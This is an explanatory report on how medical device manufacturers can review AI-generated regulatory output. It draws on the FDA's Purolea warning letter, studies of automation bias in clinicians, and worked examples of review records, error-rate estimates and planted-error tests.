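In April 2026, the FDA warned a company that had used AI tools for regulated work without properly reviewing the output. The warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), went to a manufacturer of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, which the agency had inspected the previous October. The owner had told investigators that the firm used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. It had used them to create drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which are the instructions for making and checking each batch.

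The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The owner replied that they had not known the law required it, because the AI agent had never told them.

The FDA cited the lack of review as a violation of section 211.22(c) of its drug regulations. This section requires a drug company's quality unit to review and approve all procedures and specifications, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*. Purolea had already stopped making drugs, but if it resumes and uses AI for such work, any output or recommendation "must be reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of its quality unit. Because this requirement covers recommendations as well as documents, it would include advice that someone reads in a chat window and acts on without saving.

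Earlier FDA warning letters about AI concerned whether an AI system was a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026). This letter concerned a company's use of AI in its own regulated work, but AI was only part of the case. Investigators also saw insects and filth in the building, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes.

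Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), thought the FDA objected because nobody reviewed the firm's AI-drafted documents and nobody there knew enough to see that they were wrong. She did not think the agency objected to drafting documents with AI. The FDA's warning letter is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a well-run company whose reviewer overlooked one error.

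### What carries over to device manufacturers

Purolea made drugs, and the FDA applied the drug manufacturing rules in Parts 210 and 211. A company that makes only devices follows Part 820 and ISO 13485 instead. These do not require the kind of quality control unit described in section 211.22, so the company has to specify in its own procedures who may clear AI output.

The document controls in ISO 13485 apply whether an employee or a chatbot wrote the draft, so a chatbot's draft must also be reviewed. The review must be "for adequacy", in the wording of a SafetyCulture checklist, and a procedure can be inadequate even if every sentence in it is true.

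A device manufacturer could not use Purolea's excuse either. Section 820.10 lists several other regulations that manufacturers must follow, and the FDA told commenters who asked about the list that it is not comprehensive and that manufacturers are responsible for identifying every requirement that applies to them.

In Greenlight Guru's *The Purolea Warning Letter & Validating AI in Medical Devices* (2026), a podcast for device companies, host Etienne Nichols cites section 820.20 as the device counterpart of the drug rule. That section has been empty since February 2026, three months before the episode came out. People also cite withdrawn rules, so a reviewer who works from memory may not notice when a chatbot cites one.

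The device rules already require a human check on automated label inspection. The FDA kept its own requirements for inspecting labels, partly because manufacturers had recalled devices after automatic label readers missed errors. A company may still use these readers, but a designated person must examine at least a representative sample of the labels the readers have checked. The FDA explained that companies often program the readers with only the base label, so the readers do not check details that vary, such as expiry dates.

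### A separate list of requirements

Purolea's owner could have checked every sentence the AI agent wrote, found each one accurate and still not learned that process validation was required. To find a missing requirement, a reviewer needs a list of applicable requirements drawn up without relying on the tool.

For the US rules on a device manufacturer's quality system, most of the list can come from the current Part 820, which is now short:

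- the applicable clauses of ISO 13485
- the regulations named in section 820.10(b), which cover unique device identification (Part 830), device tracking (Part 821), reports of adverse events (Part 803), and corrections and removals (Part 806)
- the extra traceability requirements for devices that support or sustain life, in section 820.10(d)
- the required contents of complaint and servicing records, in section 820.35
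- the controls on labelling and packaging, in section 820.45.

The company then adds the requirements that Part 820 does not name, such as those of other countries where it sells the device. Commenters asked the FDA to map the old rule to the new one, but the agency declined because the two are organised too differently. The FDA's page of common questions points to a published mapping between US regulations and ISO 13485. That mapping dates from 2019, so the company has to check it against the current rule.

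For a narrower question, such as whether the new plastic in the tubing connector requires a new 510(k), the list would be limited to the FDA's criteria for that decision and the facts about the device that each criterion depends on. The reviewer should note the relevant items before reading the tool's answer, because a fluent answer can influence which points seem important.

Drawing up the list may take as long as answering the question, which is a reasonable objection to using the tool. When a question comes up only once, a specialist may do better to answer it directly. The list is worth making for questions that come up often, because the company can keep it in its approved library and reuse it for each review. The list can also have gaps, so it needs an owner and a date, like any other controlled document.

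### The review, step by step

Suppose the pump manufacturer is rewriting its procedure for approving documents. An engineer asks the regulatory assistant, which still searches the open web, whether US rules require a signature on every approved record. The assistant answers "yes" and cites section 820.35, quoting its requirement to "obtain the signature for each individual who approved" a record.

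The reviewer confirms the question and scope by reading the prompt the engineer sent and checking that it gives the right device, country and purpose. Here the engineer asked only about records, but the new procedure also covers documents such as work instructions. ISO 13485 deals with documents and records in separate subclauses, so the reviewer widens the question to include documents.

**The reviewer opens each source.** The assistant's link leads to a forum thread, *Record signature requirements in proposed FDA 21 CFR 820 QMS Regulation*. The quotation is accurate, but a forum thread is not an authority for a company procedure, so the reviewer looks for the regulation itself.

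**The reviewer must check a quoted rule's version and jurisdiction.** The thread quotes a version of section 820.35 that the FDA had only proposed. The version now in force has the same title and similar opening words, but the FDA removed the sentence about signatures after commenters objected that it seemed to apply to all records. A reviewer who checked only the section number would have missed this.

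Another search result, FindLaw's *§ 21.820.40 Document controls*, could have caused the opposite problem because it sets out a signature requirement for document changes from the old Part 820, which the FDA has withdrawn. The page lists January 2025 as its last update and includes a notice advising readers to verify the law. The government's online edition of the regulations is a better place to check because it shows the date to which its text is current.

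The reviewer checks whether the quoted passage supports the whole claim, including any conditions. In its comments on the final rule, the FDA explained that "approved" in ISO 13485 means signed and dated. This applies to documents that need approval and to the types of record for which the standard requires approval, so it does not support the assistant's claim about every record.

The reviewer checks for omissions and contrary text by going through the separate list and searching for exceptions, definitions and rules that override the quoted passage. For example, the assistant's answer omits Part 11 of Title 21, the FDA's rule on electronic records and signatures, even though the company approves its documents in software.

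The reviewer decides whether to accept the answer, correct it, reject it or refer it to someone with more expertise. In this case, the reviewer rejects it and writes a new answer from the regulation, the standard and the FDA's explanation, because asking the assistant to try again would produce another answer to review.

The reviewer must give reasons for the decision, then sign and date it. A later reader could not tell from "Checked, OK" what the reviewer did. A useful reason might be, "The quoted sentence comes from the proposed rule. Signatures apply where ISO 13485 requires approval."

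Reviewing a simple answer with one source in this way may take a few minutes, but a long answer with 30 citations could take most of a day. If the reviewer does not have that time, the company should ask the tool a narrower question or leave the unreviewed parts out of the decision. Opening only five of the 30 sources would leave 25 claims unchecked.

### Who may review

Under subclause 6.2 of ISO 13485, people whose work affects product quality must be competent "on the basis of appropriate education, training, skills and experience", as Greenlight Guru's *Understanding ISO 13485 Training and Competency Requirements* quotes it. The company must determine what competence the work requires and achieve it through training or other action. The FDA counts contractors and consultants among these people and expects the company to keep careful records of employees' education, training, skills and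 experience.

A sensible test of a reviewer's competence is whether they could have answered the question without the AI tool, given enough time. Nichols similarly says in the podcast that inspecting every output works only if the reviewer knows what to look for. An engineer who designs tubing connectors may be the best judge of how a plastic behaves but may not know the criteria for a 510(k). In that case, the company can assign two reviewers and record which part each checked.

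A small manufacturer may have nobody with the right knowledge. It can hire a consultant, but the FDA expects it to work out what help it needs and assess whether the consultant can provide that help. Purolea did not assess its AI agent this way. The FDA advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant if it resumes production.

ISO 13485 does not require a second person to review every piece of work, but some activities need more independence. Under the subclause on internal audits, GoAudits' *ISO 13485 Checklist* includes a check that the auditors are trained and objective. If a company uses an AI gap assessment in an internal audit, the person who wrote the procedures should not review the assessment.

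The old Part 820 required each design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the design stage being reviewed. The current rule doesn't explicitly require this, although ISO 13485 still calls for representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists. A company could go further and require an independent reviewer for any AI output that affects a high-risk process, because the engineer who asked the question may want a particular answer and may have worded the prompt to suit it.

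Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff had AI literacy, which means the skills and knowledge to use AI systems in an informed way and to recognise their risks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty, partly because of the burden on smaller companies. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

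Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The duty applies to companies that use general-purpose chatbots and covers contractors who operate AI systems for them. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur says in *AI literacy* that companies need neither standardised training nor outside certificates. It still recommends keeping records of any training, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

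The competence requirement in ISO 13485 is stricter than Article 4 because it concerns what the person can do. A reviewer who has completed a course on language models but does not know Part 820 would help the company meet Article 4, but would not be competent to review a gap assessment. A regulatory specialist who knows Part 820 well may still need training on how these tools fail, for example by accurately quoting a rule that has been withdrawn.

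### The review record

The record should allow someone who was not there to repeat the review. No rule sets out a form for reviews of AI output, but a manufacturer could base one on the steps above and record:

- the question, its purpose, and the device and market concerned
- the full prompt and answer, including any retrieved passages and stored notes
- the tool, model version, access route and settings, as far as the company knows them
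- the list of requirements used, with its version
- each source the reviewer opened, with its date, status and country
- the errors and omissions found
- the decision, the reasons for it and any follow-up work
- the reviewer's name and role, with a signature and date.

The reviewer can sign electronically, but 21 CFR Part 11 requires the signed record to include the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. The signature must also be linked to its record so that nobody can copy it to another. Typing "reviewed by" and a name under a chatbot's answer would not meet these requirements.

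A chat history is a poor substitute for this record. Users may be able to delete it, and it usually shows what the tool answered but not what the reviewer checked. Nichols also warns against pasting chatbot output into unmanaged text files, because the company then loses control of versions and changes. If a manufacturer stores records away from the inspected site, the FDA expects it to produce them within a working day or two. A company that leaves its only copy with an AI vendor should make sure it can retrieve the copy that quickly.

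A review record is more useful if it includes counts as well as reasons. Where ISO 13485 calls for evidence, the FDA recommends recording quantitative data where appropriate and in proportion to the risk. For each review, the company could record the time spent and the number of claims checked, corrections made and omissions found. If a reviewer approves 200 answers in a row with no corrections, the tool may be very good or the reviewer may have stopped checking carefully. The company can find out which by having a second person repeat some of the reviews.

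### A framework that links each item to its evidence

Much of this record could be created while the tool is working. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way to do this for safety analysis, the work of finding out how a device might cause harm. The researchers, mainly at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, 38 of which relied mainly on prompting. They found that studies often included an expert but did not always define the expert's role clearly.

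One framework breaks the model's output into "source-linked safety items". Each item contains one statement with its source documents and their versions, the reasoning, the assumptions and any warnings about weak support. The reviewer inspects the evidence and accepts, rejects, edits, merges or splits the item, giving a short justification for important decisions. The item also records later changes. If a requirement changes, the system finds the items linked to it and sends them back for review.

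One of their examples is a software change to an infusion pump that affects how it detects a blocked line. The model suggests that a delayed alarm could leave a patient with too little of the drug before staff respond. Its sources are a software requirement, an earlier risk analysis, a test of the alarm and a complaint about a delayed response. The system flags the item as a possible duplicate and as needing a check of the evidence at low flow rates. The reviewer merges it with an existing hazard and explains that the new alarm timing adds another way for the harm to occur.

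This is more useful to a reviewer than a long report with references at the end, because each decision concerns one statement and its evidence. But if the model's output omits a hazard, there is no item for it and so no warning. The framework is meant to support a systematic search for rare hazards, and some of its automatic checks generate objections and questions for the reviewer. Gangopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that these checks cannot prove an item correct. A reviewer would still need a separate list of hazards to compare with the items.

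Nobody has yet shown that the framework improves reviews. Gangopadhyay and colleagues plan to compare it with simple prompting and with ordinary document retrieval, using at least two types of device and analyses prepared by experts. They will measure how many of the experts' items each method finds, how many claims lack support and how long the review takes. They would count a larger number of hazards as a success only if the quality of the review or the evidence also improved.

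### A completed review of a gap assessment

A gap assessment compares a company's procedures with a set of requirements to find what is missing. Many device manufacturers have had reason to do one in 2026, because FDA investigators may read records from before the new Part 820 took effect. The FDA suggests that a comparison may help companies show that these older records meet the new rule.

Suppose the pump manufacturer's quality manager asks the regulatory assistant to compare the company's procedures on audits, complaints, traceability and labelling with the current US rule, and the assistant reports no gaps. The manager wrote the audit procedure, so a regulatory specialist does the review. Before reading the assessment, the specialist takes the company's list of requirements from the approved library, checks it against the current Part 820 and marks the items that concern these four subjects.

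| Subject | Assistant's finding | Result of the review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audits | No gap. Section 820.180(c) exempts audit reports from FDA inspection | The exemption ended in February 2026 | Reject |
| Complaints | No gap. The form contains the required information | The form has all seven items in section 820.35(a) | Accept |
| Traceability | Subclause 7.5.9.2 does not apply because the pump is not an implant | Section 820.10(d) extends it to some devices that are not implants | Refer to the head of regulatory affairs |
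| Labelling | None | Section 820.45 applies, and the procedure does not meet it | Add as a gap |

The specialist can detect the error in the audit finding by opening the source. The company's procedure requires staff to withhold internal audit reports from FDA investigators, and the assistant approved it based on a rule that no longer exists. If nobody had caught this, an employee following the procedure could have refused an investigator a record the agency is entitled to see.

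The complaint finding is correct, but the specialist still compares the form with the regulation item by item. The form has spaces for the device's name, the date of receipt, the device identifier, the complainant's contact details, the nature of the complaint, any correction or corrective action, and any reply.

The traceability finding is harder to assess. Section 820.10(d) applies subclause 7.5.9.2 to devices that support or sustain life if their failure, in proper use, could reasonably be expected to cause a significant injury. The assistant's reasoning looks sound to anyone who reads only the standard, because the subclause's title refers to implantable devices and the pump stays outside the body. Whether the subclause applies to the pump may depend on which drugs it delivers. The specialist does not have enough information to decide, so the head of regulatory affairs has to.

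The manager asked about labelling, but the assistant's report has no finding on it and still concludes that there are no gaps. The specialist notices the omission because section 820.45 is on the list and has nothing next to it. ISO 13485 has only a brief requirement on labelling operations, and the FDA added its own more detailed one. The company's sterile tubing sets carry an expiry date, but its automatic reader compares each label only with the base design. Nobody checks the date or examines a sample of the labels that the reader has passed.

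The specialist rejects the overall conclusion of "no gaps" and records the reason for each decision. For labelling, the specialist writes: "The assistant omitted this. Section 820.45(a) requires a check of the expiry date, but the current procedure has no such check and no human sampling after the automatic reader." The specialist then signs the review as completed with corrections.

The quality manager withdraws the instruction about audit reports and opens a corrective action for the labels, which includes checking whether any tubing sets have shipped with the wrong date. The traceability question stays open, with a named owner and a deadline, and the company does not use the assessment as evidence of compliance on that point.

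## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

The specialist who reviewed the pump manufacturer's gap assessment rejected a finding that relied on a withdrawn rule and noticed that a finding on labelling was missing. Reviewers in experiments often do worse, even experts who know the tool makes mistakes. No published experiment appears to have tested the regulatory staff of device manufacturers, so the best evidence comes from studies of doctors who check AI advice or edit AI drafts.

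### The two forms of automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research on two kinds of error that automation bias causes. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem that the tool did not raise. In the gap assessment, accepting the old exemption for audit reports would have been an error of commission, and overlooking the labels, which the assistant's report did not flag, would have been an error of omission.

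Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that the bias affects both experts and beginners, and both teams and individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They linked it to complacency, which sets in when people have to divide their attention between manual tasks and an automated one. A specialist who checks a chatbot's answers while finishing a submission is in much the same position.

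*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed studies from several fields, focusing on health care. Most found that decision-support systems improved performance overall, but the new errors these systems introduced often went unrecognised. Recent experiments with language models show similarly mixed results.

### Experiments with language models

The experiment closest to document review is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft had a typo in a drug's name and another gave outdated vaccination advice. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a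 child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each erroneous draft unedited. Yet 90% of them said they trusted the drafts. Among these errors, the outdated vaccination advice is most like a chatbot citing a withdrawn section of Part 820, since both are fluent and were once correct. The simulation had no group that wrote replies unaided, so it does not show how many of these mistakes the physicians would have made on their own.

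Training in AI did not protect physicians from AI errors in a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. Using the tool was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

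Physicians who received flawed AI recommendations on three of the six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received sound ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. This difference is averaged over all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably larger. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measured the harm from wrong advice, not the overall effect of having the tool.

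In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its citations, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

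Physicians were more likely to give up a correct answer when they thought a citation supported the tool's wrong answer. In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the tool was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought that none of the citations supported the tool, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought that at least one did. The numbers are small, and harder questions may explain part of the gap, because the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Still, in a review that consists of opening the source, a specialist who finds a passage that seems to fit, such as the text of a proposed rule, may be easier to mislead than one who finds nothing.

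The same data can also make automation bias look rare or common, depending on which decisions are counted. The physicians replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 3% of all 736 decisions, but they abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which the tool was wrong, or 35%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Those 560 also include assessments in which the advice was right. A manufacturer needs to know the share of wrong outputs that its reviewers miss, which can be several times higher than the rate across all decisions.

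Human review can work well when the reviewer already knows what the text should be. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone who dictated a sentence can usually recognise a wrong word in it. *For the record* adds that omissions may be especially hard to find.

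The evidence on legal documents comes mainly from court cases. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes an Australian murder case in which a senior barrister cited judgments that an AI tool had invented, and later apologised to the court. Such cases show that qualified people can miss obvious errors even when the stakes are high. They can't show how often reviewers catch errors, because nobody counts the filings in which a lawyer found the invented judgments in time.

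### How many errors pass the review

A company can combine the quality of the tool and the quality of the review in one estimate:

errors that pass = items × error rate × share missed

Suppose the pump manufacturer's technical file checker assesses 500 requirements and gets 30 of them (6%) wrong. If the expert catches 70% of those errors, 9 remain after review.

The company then installs a better model that gets only 1% wrong. After months of good results, the expert reads less carefully and catches only 30% of the errors. On average, 500 × 0.01 × 0.70 = 3.5 errors now get past the expert.

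| Tool and review | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% wrong, 70% caught | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 1% wrong, 70% caught | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1% wrong, 30% caught | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 1% wrong, no review | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6% wrong, 30% caught | 30 | 9 | 21 |

The better tool more than halves the errors that reach the record, even though the review is much weaker. Even without review, the better tool would let through fewer errors than the old tool with the careful expert. A company that looked only at the catch rate would wrongly conclude that the process had got worse.

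The weaker review still matters, because the advisory path depends on it. The review used to remove 21 errors and now removes 1.5, so the company relies almost entirely on the tool's accuracy, which it may have tested only lightly because a person was checking. If an update or a new type of document brings the error rate back to 6% and the expert's review stays this weak, 21 errors will get through. Biro and colleagues similarly suspected that physicians in their simulation became less watchful because most of the drafts were sound.

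A single catch rate can also hide the types of error that reviewers find hardest to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, argues that people need error rates for each task and type of error, because a misspelled word, an invented citation and a missing authority are not equally easy to detect. Suppose 20 of the 30 errors are false statements, of which the expert catches 17, and 10 are omissions, of which the expert catches 4. The overall catch rate is still 70%, but omissions make up two thirds of the errors the expert misses, though they are only a third of all the errors.

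The formula counts a wrong page number and a missed safety requirement as one error each, so the company should make a separate estimate for serious errors. It also doesn't count errors that a reviewer introduces by changing correct outputs.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Some of the most direct evidence supports warning reviewers about doubtful AI answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. Each physician diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. The ratings were averages from three other language models from different families.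 This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not see the warnings (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial does not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The light depends on the other models detecting the error. In the AI Act test by Virgolin and colleagues, eight systems often left out the same point, and the light could then show green for a wrong answer. A manufacturer could use such a signal to select some answers for a longer review, but the rest would still need review.

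**Explanations have mixed results.** In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI, while the other two formats made no statistically significant difference.

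Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct errors. Some of their other figures only weakly support this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists agreed with the model in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. With the ranked list, they agreed with a wrong first choice in 80.0% of such cases. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but not when the comparison was limited to cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong.

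In an earlier study cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. For the regulatory assistant, this favours a short quotation with its date and legal status over a page of persuasive reasoning.

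Judging before seeing the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to the same research, but does not eliminate it. Every physician in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered first, and they still abandoned a right answer in 35% of the cases in which the tool was wrong. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it cannot show how much the order helped. Recording an initial judgement also lets a manufacturer see where the tool changed a decision. If the specialist writes "submission needed" before opening the assistant's answer and "no submission needed" afterwards, a colleague can review that case ahead of others.

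Training may reduce automation bias without removing it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training cannot prevent the bias, and the 20-hour course did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from it, though that trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. But *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, describes a flight simulation in which participants who learned about the bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group.

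Knowledge of the subject also helps only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. By these figures, a senior specialist is a better reviewer than a junior one, but a single senior review would still miss many errors.

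The evidence for requiring reviewers to write down a reason is indirect. The Johner Institute recommends demanding concrete review results, and *Check the box!* reports that, in flight simulations, making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions could reduce automation bias. Neither source tested whether written reasons help reviewers catch more errors. A reviewer can also copy the reason from the AI's answer, so the form should ask for something the answer does not contain, such as the source's status on the regulator's own site.

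Adding a second reviewer may reduce missed errors by less than a simple calculation implies. If each of two reviewers misses 30% of errors independently, both miss only 9%, and 2.7 of the 30 errors pass instead of 9. But in the flight simulation that *Check the box!* describes, crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone.

Reviewers also tend to miss the same errors. Suppose that 20 of the 30 errors are easy and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while 10 are hard and each reviewer catches 20%. One reviewer catches 19 + 2 = 21 errors, which is again 70%. After a second review, almost no easy errors remain, but 10 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 6.4 hard ones do. The second reviewer therefore catches fewer than three more errors. The second review would probably be more useful if that reviewer worked from the list of requirements without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the AI's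 answer.

### Measuring a review with planted errors

A manufacturer can measure how well its own specialists review its own tool by planting known errors in outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. The experiments above can't measure this. A coordinator takes correct outputs from closed cases, changes some of them, records the changes, and mixes all the outputs with the ordinary work. The changes should resemble the tool's real mistakes, such as a withdrawn section number, another country's deadline or a missing requirement. The coordinator has to remove every test item before it can enter a quality record. Reviewers should know that the company runs such tests, but not which items are tests.

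If the reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%. With so few errors, the exact 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 46% to 88%. If the true rate were 46%, reviewers would catch 14 or more of the 20 only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 88%, they would catch 14 or fewer about as rarely.

This interval means that reviewers could miss about 4 to 16 of the 30 errors in the 500 requirements. If they caught only 10 out of 20 in the next test, the drop could easily be chance. If the company planted 100 errors and the reviewers caught 70, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 79%.

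The company should report false statements and omissions separately. If the 14 catches were 11 of 12 false statements and 3 of 8 omissions, for example, that would suggest that reviewers check the text well but rarely compare it with the list of requirements. Eight omissions are too few for a precise rate, since the interval for 3 out of 8 runs from about 9% to 76%, but the result would be a good reason to plant more omissions.

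A test can also overstate how well reviewers catch errors if it contains too many of them. In the two trials with deliberate errors, physicians who received flawed recommendations got them in half of their cases. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, 22% of the drafts contained errors.

 

Reviewers are likely to look harder when every second or fifth item contains an error than when one in a hundred does, so a test with such frequent errors probably overstates the catch rate in daily work. If the company plants errors at a more realistic rate of one per 50 outputs, it needs 1,000 outputs to plant 20. A small manufacturer may take a year to produce that many and will have to accept a rough estimate of the catch rate until then. None of these experiments tested whether planted errors also keep reviewers alert.

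### Whether review costs more time than the tool saves

A common objection is that a proper review takes longer than doing the work without AI. Lawyers face the same problem, which *From Process to Evidence* calls the "verification-value paradox". Without evidence of where a tool fails, lawyers must either check everything or accept a significant risk.

The measured time savings are small. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports on an NYU study in which AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. If 20 seconds is 7% of the time, a reply normally takes just under five minutes, and 20 more seconds of checking would cancel the gain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. Many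 felt less burdened, but the measured time savings were inconsistent.

Other work took longer with AI. In a randomised trial described in *AI Consilium*, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In a simulation described in *For the record*, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary detail in drafts can add to the editing. Dartmouth notes elsewhere that the researchers have not yet measured how long doctors spend on it.

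Some of the measured time savings may come from weak review. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, each erroneous draft was sent unedited by more than a third of the physicians, which takes less time than correcting it. Time pressure can also make review less accurate. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, it left the rate of automation bias at about 7%, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth.

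No comparable times exist for device regulatory work, so a manufacturer has to measure its own:

time saved = time without the tool − (time to use it + time to review + time to correct)

Suppose a specialist needs 60 minutes to answer a question about a design change without an AI assistant. With the assistant, the specialist spends 5 minutes writing the prompt, 40 reviewing the answer and 5 correcting it, which saves 10 minutes. Cutting the review to 10 minutes would save 40 minutes overall, but the specialist could no longer open every source or go through the list of requirements. If the full review takes 55 minutes, using the assistant takes 5 minutes longer than working without it.

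The assistant may still be worth using. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered every question before seeing the tool's answer, so the tool saved them no time, but they then corrected almost five wrong answers for each right answer they changed to a wrong one. A specialist who answers a difficult question alone and then uses the assistant to look for missed requirements would spend a few extra minutes and might get the same benefit.

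## Keeping an advisory tool from becoming the only authority

A specialist who answers a question before consulting the assistant still has an independent view. A company can lose that independence without anyone deciding to give it up. Its procedure still calls the tool advisory and a person still signs every record, but the signature no longer shows that anyone checked the answer.

### How the change happens without a decision

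Suppose the infusion pump manufacturer gives its regulatory assistant to two specialists who assess design changes.

| Month | What happens | What the records cite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both specialists open the regulation behind every answer | The regulation |
| 5 | After about 80 answers with few corrections, they open a source only when an answer looks odd | The regulation, as the assistant cited it |
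| 8 | Under a deadline, one of them copies in the answer that a new plastic needs no 510(k), and signs | The assistant's answer, as the company's own reasoning |
| 12 | An engineer who wants to buy the plastic elsewhere cites the month 8 record, and the reviewer confirms that it exists | The month 8 record |
| 15 | The company adds its closed design-change records to the assistant's library | The month 8 record, now as the assistant's source |
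| 19 | The senior specialist retires, and the company leaves the post empty because reviews take so little time | Earlier records |

In month 8, the specialist could still easily catch the mistake by opening the FDA's criteria and noticing that the answer doesn't address whether the drug touches the connector. By month 12, the same answer has a document number and a signature, so it looks like a decision that someone reasoned through.

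From month 15, the assistant can retrieve its own earlier answer and present it as a controlled document. A specialist who opens that source will find it supports the new answer. By month 19, the remaining specialist has not worked through a 510(k) question unaided for over a year and has no colleague to ask.

This company is invented, but people in the industry describe similar first steps. Setty's *Is Your Organization Ready to Govern AI in Regulatory Affairs?* describes an employee under deadline who uses a public AI tool to draft a reply to a regulator's questions about a submission. The draft reads well and passes review, but nobody records the tool, the prompt, the version or the check. Nothing goes wrong that time, which probably makes the next person more willing to do the same.

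Habits like this can form before a procedure exists. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Embrace AI in regulatory, but ensure humans are ‘in the loop’*, reports on a conference where the consultant Maarten ter Mors said that many uses of AI would come from workers rather than executives, and urged companies to let staff experiment. Another speaker, the regulatory affairs director Joseph-Richardson Larbi, recalled his shock at how accurately ChatGPT had set out the EU's rules for classifying devices. An experience like that is good evidence that the tool can answer that question, but people easily take it as evidence that the tool will be right about the next one too.

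Another risk is that managers who plan staffing around expected time savings will cut the posts that verification depends on. At a session on clinical evaluation covered by Al-Faruque (2025) in *Experts*, speakers said that specialised AI tools could save researchers 60–80% of their time. But one of them, Carole Robin, warned that generative AI "doesn't reduce the need for verification, but shifts the effort".

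### Why a label or an instruction is not enough

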